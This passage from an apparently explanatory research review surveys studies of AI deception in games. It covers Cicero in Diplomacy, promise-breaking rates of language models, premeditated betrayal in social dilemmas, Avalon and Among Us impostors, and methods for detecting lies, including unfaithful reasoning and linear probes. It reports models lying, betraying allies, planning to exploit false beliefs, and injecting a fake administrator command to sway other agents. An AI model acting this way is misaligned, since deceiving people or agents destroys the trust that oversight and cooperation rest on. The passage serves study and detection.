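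The players marked 842 of their messages, or about 5 percent, as lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues later sorted these lies by type in *Should I Trust You?* (2025) and found that only 286 concerned deceptive moves. The others included false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information. Even a perfect comparison of promises with orders would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the lies.

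### Cicero's plans and messages

The best-known Diplomacy agent is Cicero, which Meta introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero separates deciding what to do from deciding what to say:

1. A planning program reads the board and the conversations, predicts what every player will do, and chooses moves for Cicero.
2. It passes an "intent" to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The intent contains the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it wants from the player it is addressing.
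3. The language model writes a message that fits the intent. It learned to do this from human games in which the developers had automatically labelled messages with the moves they seemed to refer to.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or seem likely to damage Cicero's position.

Cicero replans during the conversation, so a message can accurately describe its plan when sent but be out of date a minute later.

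Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game.

### Whether Cicero was honest

Cicero's designers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. They based its messages on the moves it planned to make, even though this could reveal an attack to its victim. By their account, when Cicero broke a promise to leave a territory alone, it had usually changed its plan.

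Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception in the journal *Patterns*. In one of their examples, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of mind doesn't explain this well, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England and kept to that agreement afterward.

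In another example, Cicero's servers went down for several minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Basing messages on intended moves could not have prevented this falsehood, because it did not concern a move. Cicero probably learned to give such answers from the human conversations it was trained on, where they would often have been true.

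Cicero's designers and critics are partly describing different things. The designers built a system whose messages normally reflect its current plan, and the critics found conversations in which it still misled people. The filters can also block a message that would warn a victim, so Cicero may conceal its plans even when everything it sends is true. Park and colleagues' examples show that honesty was not guaranteed, but a few chosen conversations cannot show how often Cicero was dishonest.

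In a later, more systematic study, researchers ran 24 games between Cicero and human players and gathered more than 27,000 messages, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). They analysed the conversations using Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, summarise the result as showing that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy, not better communication. Deception is therefore unlikely to have been its main advantage, however one interprets the North Sea example.

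### Agents that break agreements and agents that punish them

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that exchange formal proposals instead of ordinary language, which avoids the difficulty of interpreting sentences. Two players can agree to restrict the orders they will give in the coming turn, but an agent can then break the agreement.

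Agents that could make agreements did better than those that could not, as long as everyone kept the agreements. The researchers then added two kinds of "deviators". The first signs agreements and then chooses its orders as if it had not. The second assumes its partner will keep the agreement and looks for the orders that best exploit this. The second kind gained a clear advantage over agents that always kept their word.

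Because the researchers programmed these rules, they knew why an agent broke each agreement. The agent that ignores its agreements has no plan to mislead anyone, while the agent that exploits its partner's compliance behaves much more like a deceiver. Someone who saw only one broken agreement could easily confuse the two agents.

Kramár and colleagues also tested two responses to a deviator. The other agents could stop making agreements with it, or they could actively work against it for the rest of the game, even when this somewhat hurt their own results. Punishing deviators greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements. When a deviator could learn when to break its word against such opponents, it mostly kept its agreements.

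Punishment deters players from breaking agreements best when the game is far from over. Suppose, using invented figures, that a player gains one supply centre now by breaking an agreement, then loses 0.3 of a centre to the victim's retaliation in each later turn. With ten turns left, the player loses 3 centres and ends up worse off, but with two turns left, the player loses only 0.6 and still comes out ahead.

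Punishment also requires the other players to recognise that someone broke an agreement. This is easy with formal proposals but harder with ordinary messages such as "I'll try to help you in the south". And because agents punish what a player does, whatever the intention, they would punish a player who made an honest mistake in the same way as one who had lied.

### Flagging offers that are too good to be true

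Players would benefit more from a warning before they submit their orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a program for this called CTRL-D, which looks for offers that are attractive if honest but costly to accept if they are not. It has four steps:

1. It looks for messages in which one player asks another to give a specific order, and translates them into proposals using Abstract Meaning Representation. A proposal from player *j* to player *i* consists of the action *â*ᵢ that *j* requests and the action *â*ⱼ that *j* promises.
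2. It uses Cicero's strategy to choose an action *a*ᵢ that *i* might otherwise have taken. It also considers an action *a*ⱼ that *j* might take instead of keeping the promise.
3. It uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do after a given combination of moves, to calculate three numbers called bait, switch and edge.
4. It gives these numbers and a numerical representation of the message's wording to a small neural network, which decides whether to flag the message.

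If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the estimated values for the two players, then

bait = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ),

switch = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ),

edge = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses by accepting if the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what the sender gains from the recipient's acceptance if the sender breaks the promise.

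In the earlier example, suppose that France would otherwise have moved to Burgundy. If Germany stays in Munich, France's position is worth 6 after moving to Picardy and 5 after moving to Burgundy, so the bait is 1. If France goes to Picardy and Germany invades Burgundy, France's position is worth only 2, so the switch is 4. Invading Burgundy is worth 7 to Germany if France goes to Picardy, but only 4 if France also moves to Burgundy, because the armies would block each other. The edge is therefore 3. All three numbers are positive, so the offer deserves suspicion.

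Bait, switch and edge don't directly measure Germany's temptation to break its promise, which is the difference between what Germany gets from invading Burgundy and from staying in Munich once France has accepted. If staying were worth 8 to Germany, it would have no reason to invade, but all three measures would be unchanged.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 human messages, 80 of which the senders had labelled as lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that received the message, the state of the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. In one version, Llama judged whether the message was deceptive. In the other, the software flagged a message if at least half of the proposed orders differed from the predicted ones. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that were flagged.

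| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D, with proposals corrected by people | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier neural network from Peskov and colleagues | 26.3% | 17.1% |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and wrongly flagged one truthful message. Llama, when judging messages directly, caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5 percent of all messages. Its precision was 9.5 percent, hardly better than the 8 percent expected from flagging messages at random, since 8 percent of all messages were lies.

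Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to maximise recall so that players would stop and think about suspicious offers. Their program instead misses three-quarters of lies, though its warnings are usually right. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal it could analyse.

CTRL-D's one false alarm shows the limits of judging honesty from incentives. Germany had promised not to interfere with a Russian move. CTRL-D correctly found that Germany could gain in the short term by breaking this promise, but Germany kept it.

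The 95 percent figure rests on only 20 flagged messages. CTRL-D's precision fell to 72.7 percent on a much larger collection of games involving people and Cicero. Players in those games had not labelled their own lies, so human reviewers compared the senders' commitments with their final orders. The lower figure therefore measures how well the program predicts broken promises, including promises that the sender originally meant. Llama's second version reached 28.2 percent precision on the same collection. Llama 3.1 8B is weak by current standards, so these comparisons do not show how a stronger language model would do.

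### How often language models break promises

General-purpose language models can now play complete games of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy and colleagues had models play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a smaller model. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders. For four of the models, the researchers also compared France's promises with what it did next, over eight games per model.

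One copy of GPT-4o identified and classified the promises. If a message seemed to contain several, this copy kept only the one it was most confident about. A second copy judged whether France's next orders broke the promise, either by contradicting it or by failing to act on it. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. The rate depended heavily on what the model had promised.

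| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much different promises would restrict them, and break the most restrictive ones. A simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to keep by accident. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing in particular, while a promise of support requires one specific, valid order. A model that forgot all its promises would therefore keep most promises not to interfere and break most promises of support.

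The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. Duffy and colleagues report that support orders were often invalid when models used them at all, so the models probably broke some promises while trying to keep them.

Differences between models are harder to explain this way. Kimi-K2 made many more promises to join attacks than Gemini did, but this accounts for little of the gap in how often they broke promises. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 percent. It was much more likely than Gemini to break promises not to attack, which are easy to keep. Breaking such promises is better evidence of deliberate betrayal, although the model may have changed its plans after making them.

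The judging adds further uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues checked 50 messages with three GPT-4o judges set to different levels of randomness. The judges agreed 84 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.5. Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes. The second judge looked only at the next orders, so the method cannot check whether a player kept a promise about a later turn.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 5 percent of messages that human players labelled as lies. That percentage is a share of all messages, including many that contain no promise, and it excludes promises that players meant but later broke.

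### Whether lying wins

Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". These models played from prompts, so "learned" can only mean that they adapted within a game. The project's makers wrote in *AI Diplomacy*, their Product Hunt announcement, that they had wanted to see whether the models could lie and betray.

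But OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring model in Duffy and colleagues' tests, clearly did not depend on talk alone for its strength. When nobody could talk, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a statistically clear difference. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points and could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. These games were against weak opponents, so o3 may still have gained from lying to stronger ones.

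They also tested whether lies could win back trust. They set up a position in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Lying improved a power's attitude towards Turkey in 11 percent of attempts. Lies and apologies both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The most successful method, at 31 percent, was to insert a fake command from an administrator ordering the recipient to obey. This method exploits a language model's tendency to follow instructions and would be unlikely to work on a human player.

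Training on Diplomacy might make models more deceptive, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined games from the training of Qwen3-235B-A22B. The model received a reward of 1 for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent while players were planning moves. The message reward encouraged it to send more messages, whether or not they were true.

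The researchers used other language models to look for habits that changed during training. One candidate was proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. To test it, they gave an LLM judge pairs of extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and measured whether describing this habit to the judge helped it tell them apart. The improvement was not statistically significant. The test could have missed a real change, because it used few extracts, each only 250 tokens long, and a betrayal can take several turns to develop.

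### Public signals in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne (2026) studied a similar gap between words and actions in simulated crises between nuclear powers. Language models played the opposing leaders and announced their intended moves before acting. In his account for King's College London, Payne reports that Claude's actions consistently went further than its announcements once a conflict had escalated, and that its opponents were slow to notice.

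In one case, Claude signalled conventional action and then launched a nuclear attack. In its recorded reasoning, Claude predicted that the opponent would expect restraint and described the attack as one that "exploits that miscalculation". This reasoning is evidence that Claude planned to benefit from a false belief. The announcement and the attack alone could not have provided that evidence.

GPT-5.2 mostly did what it had announced and avoided escalation, often for moral reasons. In open-ended scenarios this reliability became a weakness, because opponents learned they could escalate with little risk of a strong response.

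## How trust forms and breaks over repeated play

GPT-5.2's reliability became a weakness in Payne's simulated crises, but in many games a record of keeping one's word is valuable. If players will meet again, one who breaks a promise can lose the cooperation of everyone who heard it.

### Why repetition can make talk credible

Suppose five diners agree to split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead. If one diner promises to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, the bill rises to $16, or $3.20 each. She comes out $6.80 ahead, and the others $1.80 each. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each comes out $2 ahead.

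At a single dinner, the expensive dish gives a diner $3.80 more whatever the others order, so a promise to order cheap is not credible. Now suppose that the group dines together regularly, and that after any broken promise everyone orders the expensive dish from then on. Betrayal still brings $3.80 once, but it costs $1 at every later dinner. If another dinner follows each one with probability *p*, the expected number of later dinners is *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping the promise therefore pays if

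*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 3.8,

which means that *p* must be at least about 0.79. With *p* at 0.9, a diner can expect nine more dinners, so betrayal costs $9 to gain $3.80. With *p* at 0.5, she can expect only one more, and betrayal pays.

A player's promise is still cheap talk, but it is credible because the others can see what she orders and will react to it. Hidden-role games weaken both conditions, since players often can't tell whether a claim was false until the game ends, and the group can't punish a liar in later rounds once it has voted her out.

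Listeners may also be unsure of a speaker's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) showed that a speaker can then become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but sometimes gains by exploiting that reputation to deceive. The Demon who won trust with a true accusation in Blood on the Clocktower did something similar within one game. Partners can limit the damage by raising the stakes gradually, as they do in the model in *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) when the conflict of interest may be large.

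A player can build a reputation for honesty without always acting the same way. For example, an ally who sometimes cannot help can remain credible by saying so in advance. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) showed in *A Reputation for Honesty* that a patient player can secure a high payoff this way when others are unsure which actions that player can take.

The threat to ignore an adviser who lies is less credible when the adviser is the only source of information. Carrying it out also hurts the listener, so both would prefer to start again, and nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. An adviser who expects to be forgiven has less reason to be honest. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) proves that in equilibria that survive this kind of renegotiation, the listener always falls short of the best result that repetition could otherwise support.

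### Recording the plan before the promise

*When Agents Lie* reports how language models behave in repeated games of this kind, including the diners' game. The researchers put five agents in a group and ran each round in four steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take and its reasoning, having considered what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their intended actions in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier announcements.
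3. Each agent rereads its own plan, sees all the announcements and privately chooses its action.
4. The software reveals all the actions and payoffs. Each agent then gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short assessment, which it sees when it plans the next round.

The researchers ran every combination of model and game 20 times, for ten rounds each time. The prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome but did not tell them how many rounds they would play. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five agents in a group were copies of one model. The figures in brackets, calculated from the paper's results, are premeditation rates, meaning the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan.

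| Game | Central problem | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Sharing a bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol Bar | Going to the bar pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Everyone gets nothing if the group catches too many fish | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
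| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone suffers if nobody volunteers | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | Players share a pool whether or not they contribute | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort determines everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (–) | 25.0% (75%) |

Commitment breaking ranged from 0 percent for Claude in Weakest Link to 98.6 percent for Llama in El Farol Bar. The paper's conclusion mistakenly attributes this whole range to a single model, but each model's rate did vary widely between games. A model's honesty in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its honesty in another.

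In the three conditions with the most broken announcements, nearly all the breaks were already in the written plan. In Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT usually announced what it had planned, then changed its action after hearing the others. Someone who saw only announcements and actions, as researchers do in most studies of Diplomacy, could not have told these cases apart.

The plans are still only text that the models wrote when asked. The planning prompt has separate questions for the intended action and the announcement, which may suggest that they could differ. The final action prompt repeats the agent's plan, which encourages it to follow through. The formula is also slightly too broad in games with numerical choices. An agent that planned to catch two fish, announced three and caught four would count as having premeditated the break, although the verbal definition excludes this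 case.

Without a planning step, models may say much less about breaking their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested nine models in single-round games and assigned the agents' announcements. Agents broke them in about 56.6 percent of scenarios, and most of the models did so without saying they were breaking a promise.

### How honesty changed over ten rounds

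Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of Diner's Dilemma, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in each later round. In Public Goods, the share of announcements broken fell over the ten rounds from 100 to 8 percent for Claude and from 97 to 5 percent for GPT. In Tragedy of the Commons, Claude's share fell from 95 to 41 percent.

Announcements sometimes became more honest without cooperation increasing. Claude's diners stopped promising to order the cheap dish but kept ordering the expensive one. They earned almost exactly 2.00 in every round, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish.

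The difference is clearer in Public Goods. Each player starts with five tokens and may put some into a pool, which the software multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. By the last round, both groups had become honest, but only the Claude players had become more generous. Their average payoff was 6.07, which means they were contributing about two tokens each. The GPT players averaged 5.03, so they were contributing almost nothing.

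GPT became less honest over ten rounds of Volunteer's Dilemma. In this game, a volunteer receives 0, and a player who doesn't volunteer receives 1 if somebody else does and −5 if nobody does. GPT broke 10 percent of its announcements in the first round, 38 percent in the sixth and 33 percent in the tenth. The researchers suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to others. If so, it did this poorly, because its average payoff was −0.73, and each player would have received 0 if all had volunteered.

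Some habits also did not change with repetition. GPT acted against at least 90 percent of its announcements in every round of Diner's Dilemma, and Llama did the same in both Diner's Dilemma and El Farol Bar.

### Broken promises that hurt nobody

In Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama players broke their word about equally often, but in opposite directions. GPT players mostly announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2.00 a round. Llama players announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and each earned an average of 2.99. Almost every Llama player did this in almost every round, and all of them earned more than they would have by ordering the dish they announced.

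A diner who promises to order the expensive meal but orders the cheap one gives up $3.80 and saves each of the other four diners $1.20. Shi and Zhang's companion study, which sorts broken promises by their effects on the agent and the group, would classify this as altruistic. Its other categories are selfish, win-win and sabotaging. How often an agent breaks its promises shows how reliable its word is, but the payoffs are needed to tell whether anyone was harmed.

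The agents' trust scores did not capture this distinction. Llama players gave one another an average of 1.07 out of 5, slightly less than the 1.17 that GPT players gave one another. A score of 1 means "will definitely defect/lie", which combines two predictions. For Llama players, only the prediction about lying was correct.

Trust scores followed honesty in mixed groups too. When one GPT agent spoke first among four Claude agents, everyone still earned about 2.00 a round, but most announcements were true. Claude's average trust in GPT rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five, as the agents learned to believe one another when they said they would order the expensive dish.

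### When models read announcements differently

In Diner's Dilemma, ordering cheap meals worked well for Llama agents when they played with each other but badly when they played with other models. The table shows average payoffs when one Llama agent joined four agents of another model.

| | Llama | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama speaks first, among GPT agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama speaks last, among GPT agents | 0.23 | 2.68 |
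| Llama speaks first, among Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Llama speaks last, among Claude agents | −0.10 | 2.67 |

The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through the tenth. The researchers attribute it to Llama treating announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If four agents announce the cheap dish and Llama believes them, it orders the cheap dish too. The others then order the expensive dish, so Llama earns −1.80 and each of them earns 3.20.

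This explanation fits the GPT groups fairly well, since GPT broke 79 percent of its announcements when Llama spoke first. It fits the Claude groups less well, since Claude broke only 14 percent of its announcements. The payoffs imply that Claude nearly always ordered the expensive dish while Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time, so Llama must often have ordered the cheap dish after most of the others had truthfully announced that they would not. A simpler possibility is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish in this game whatever it hears, as it did among its own copies.

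The researchers also measured compliance, or how often an agent's action matched another agent's announcement, but the two can match by coincidence. A better test would be to change one announcement and see whether Llama's order changes, a method Lowe and colleagues used for invented symbols. The results for larger minorities are puzzling. With two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the paper's table gives Llama 4.38 and GPT 1.53, the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

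One model can earn more than another without exploiting it. In El Farol Bar, one Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 when it spoke first, and the Llama agents earned about 0.04. The Llama agents usually stayed at home, so the bar was usually empty for Claude. They lost nothing by this, because they earned about the same when they played only with each other. In Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, four Llama agents earned 1.95 each when Claude joined them, down from 2.99 in a group of their own.

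### Reputation across games of Avalon

Players draw new roles for each hidden-role game, so a player's honest record when loyal is no evidence that they will be loyal next time. Knowledge of a player's manner might still carry over. If Bob speaks plainly when he is loyal and evasively when he is not, his opponents can learn to recognise the difference.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon repeatedly. In the main experiment, five agents with fixed names played 50 games in a row. After each game, the software revealed everyone's role, and each agent assessed its own play and wrote an observation about every other player. Agents carried their last three self-assessments and all their accumulated observations into the next game. They referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions.

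Agents' descriptions of other players depended strongly on those players' roles. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been loyal and never when he had been on the hidden side. For Alice, the figures were 28 and 1. Ellawela suggests that agents had learned how each player behaves in each role. However, agents wrote the descriptions after learning the roles, so they may have called similar behaviour straightforward or subtle depending on the player's role. Asking for the descriptions before revealing the roles would show whether they did.

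The agents seemed to trust some players more than others. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most positive descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana received 150 places on approved missions, 46 percent more than the 103 Bob and Eve received. The difference was 38 percent when Ellawela left out cases of players choosing themselves.

All five agents were the same model, so this gap cannot reflect a lasting difference in ability. Reputation may have caused it, but so could luck in role assignment or the agents' fixed names and seats. Names alone slightly affected win rates in Costa and Vicente's games. One group of five agents is too small a sample to separate these explanations.

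Hidden players also built trust within a game by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model used medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did it in none of the 6 games in the same experiment and in 27 of 76 others. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Ellawela counted how often agents used the tactic and did not measure whether it helped them win. Hidden players also have a simpler reason to let the first mission succeed, since it has only two members and sabotage would leave just two suspects.

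There is much less evidence that deceivers exploited a good reputation from earlier games. Other players were aware of the danger. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and Eve proposed avoiding pairs the group had trusted before. In a separate comparison across group sizes, the hidden side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that memory helped deceivers overall. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, by contrast, honest role claims collapsed after the first games, and inherited strategy notes made the majority play worse.

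### When measures of trust disagree

Ellawela's two signs of trust, praise and places on a team, agreed. In other experiments, an agent's stated trust, its votes and its willingness to follow advice were not always consistent with one another.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tried to build trust between copies of a model through friendly conversation, prewritten dialogue or a prompt describing an existing relationship. They measured trust with a questionnaire, investment games and a test of whether the partner's argument could change the model's answer to an unrelated question. The argument was the same each time, so any extra persuasion had to come from the relationship.

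The trust-building methods that most improved one measure of trust often barely improved the others or made them worse. For example, friendly conversation barely changed DeepSeek-V3's answers to the questionnaire, but it made the model especially easy to persuade and led it to invest less when large sums were at stake. Someone who relied on the questionnaire would have missed both effects. The questionnaire can also overstate trust, because models tend to be agreeable and may report trust merely because their partner is friendly.

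Agents can also follow a player they have no particular reason to trust. In a Werewolf game described in *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), the first speaker questioned another player's role without evidence, and the others began to doubt that player too.

Agents' votes can differ from their stated trust because votes serve other purposes. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate 20 deals in a row. Each deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, agents updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. These scores were the only information they carried forward. By the fifth game, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 percent of assessments.

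Knowing whom to distrust did not lead to clearly more agreements, even though the four honest agents could have passed a deal by themselves in every game. The table shows how often Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement when agents chose their own criteria for trust. A hard bargainer is an honest agent that holds out for better terms.

| What the honest agents received | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
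|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Their own trust scores | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| The same scores, with instructions for using them | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% |

With one hard bargainer, the instructions made a clear difference even though the scores were the same. The comparison with fixed scores shows that the instructions worked better when the scores contained real information. When agents also formed their scores under the instructions, agreement reached 68.5 percent, clearly more than with random scores. The benefit depended on the model. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but gained less from it.

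The agents' votes partly reflected their scores. Across conditions, they accepted 46 to 58 percent of worthwhile offers from agents they trusted and 18 to 42 percent from agents they distrusted. They still rejected about half the offers from trusted agents. Some held out for better terms, and others assumed that the saboteur's opposition had already doomed the deal. A vote against a proposal was therefore weak evidence that the voter distrusted the proposer.

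An agent that responds to evidence in the right direction may still rely on its partner too little. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with 324 scenarios where they could calculate the best choice exactly. They also gave models 36 pairs of histories to see whether they changed their choices when a partner's successes or failures warranted it. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but both choices were optimal in only 86.1 percent of pairs. For example, it chose a contract with more protection than it needed after a partner succeeded, and an even stronger one after a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally in all 36 pairs.

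Sonnet also paid to check its partner's work in 29 of 32 cases where the check cost more than it was worth. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their expected losses by only 0.046. This checking may reflect poor judgment of what the information was worth, although checking is often a sign of distrust.

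## Evidence from private reasoning and internal activations

Votes, payments and broken promises do not show what an agent believed when it spoke. For language models, researchers have more direct evidence in the private reasoning a model writes before it acts and in its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. To establish that an agent knew its statement was false, researchers must show that the agent had the true information at the time and treated it as true. To establish that the agent meant to mislead, they must also show that it chose the statement for its effect on a listener.

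### What a written plan establishes

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the game of the same name, in which each agent writes a memory, a thinking process and an action at every step. In one example, an impostor plans to travel through the vents, which only impostors can use, towards a room where it has a task on its list. It adds that the task could "provide an alibi if I'm seen in the area".

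The impostor gave this explanation before anyone had accused it, so it did not invent the explanation to justify an earlier statement. In the same passage, it states that it is an impostor and wants to find a crewmate alone. If it later claimed that it had only come to do the task, the note would be strong evidence that it knew the truth and intended to mislead. Private plans also distinguished planned betrayals from changes of mind in the repeated economic games.

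The plan comes partly from the prompt, in which impostors are told that they can perform fake tasks and must craft their speech carefully, and are asked for a thorough strategy for winning.

### Why written reasoning may be unfaithful

A model generates its private reasoning word by word, just as it generates its public statements. The model reads this reasoning back, so the reasoning can influence what the model does next. But the reasoning may leave out other influences or give a reason that played no part in the decision. An agent might accuse Eli because his name came first in a list, and still write that Eli seemed nervous.

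Training can also teach a model to write down a belief that it does not otherwise use, so a written belief is more credible when it also predicts the model's behaviour. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. The training examples included written reasoning, so a model might have learned to write "the user is female" only as a set phrase. To test this, the researchers gave the models new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question did not mention it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. In 78 percent of such cases, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the gender they had been trained to believe. Those based on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60 percent.

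A written plan to deceive is much stronger evidence of deception than the lack of one is of honesty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that when a model explicitly says it intends to deceive, it usually is deceiving. But if researchers label every other case honest, they will mislabel any deception the model did not write about. They also cannot tell whether a detector tested on those labels recognises deception or only written plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues thought the models of 2025 still needed written reasoning for complicated deception. They expected this to change as models became able to do more without writing, to encode their reasoning, or to reason without words.

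### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

Each game in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's sandbox has five crewmates and two impostors. A meeting has three rounds of discussion and a vote, and the impostors win if the game reaches the 50-step limit. The agents receive the rules but no examples of deceptive play. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that the game therefore draws out open-ended deception without forcing a persona on the model or telling it to lie. However, the game still assigns some agents the impostor role, in which deception helps them win.

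Eighteen models played 2,054 games in randomly assigned seats, and each received two Elo ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. Every rating starts at 1,500. After each game, an impostor's rating changes by 32 · (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is its expected chance of winning, calculated from the gap between its rating and the crewmates' average. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates averaging 1,500 has a 64 percent expected chance of winning, so it gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a loss.

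Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but smaller and older models were about as good at detecting deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier progress was improving deception more than detection. Curvo suggested the same, but later results from Blood on the Clocktower suggested the opposite.

Team size could explain part of this difference. A model makes up half of the impostors' team but only a fifth of the crewmates' team, so its skill affects the result less when it plays a crewmate. Detection ratings would then be closer together than deception ratings even if models differed equally in both skills. The ratings also depend on wins, which an impostor can get by killing efficiently and a crewmate by finishing tasks. Mirakhor (2026) designed a later benchmark, AmongUs-X, to separate deception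 from winning by other means. It queries agents' beliefs at fixed points during meetings and covers more than 8,700 games across 21 model families.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as lying, from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and a constant of −0.5, the calculation is

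0.8 · 2 + 0.3 · (−1) − 0.4 · 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, and 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.6)) = 0.65.

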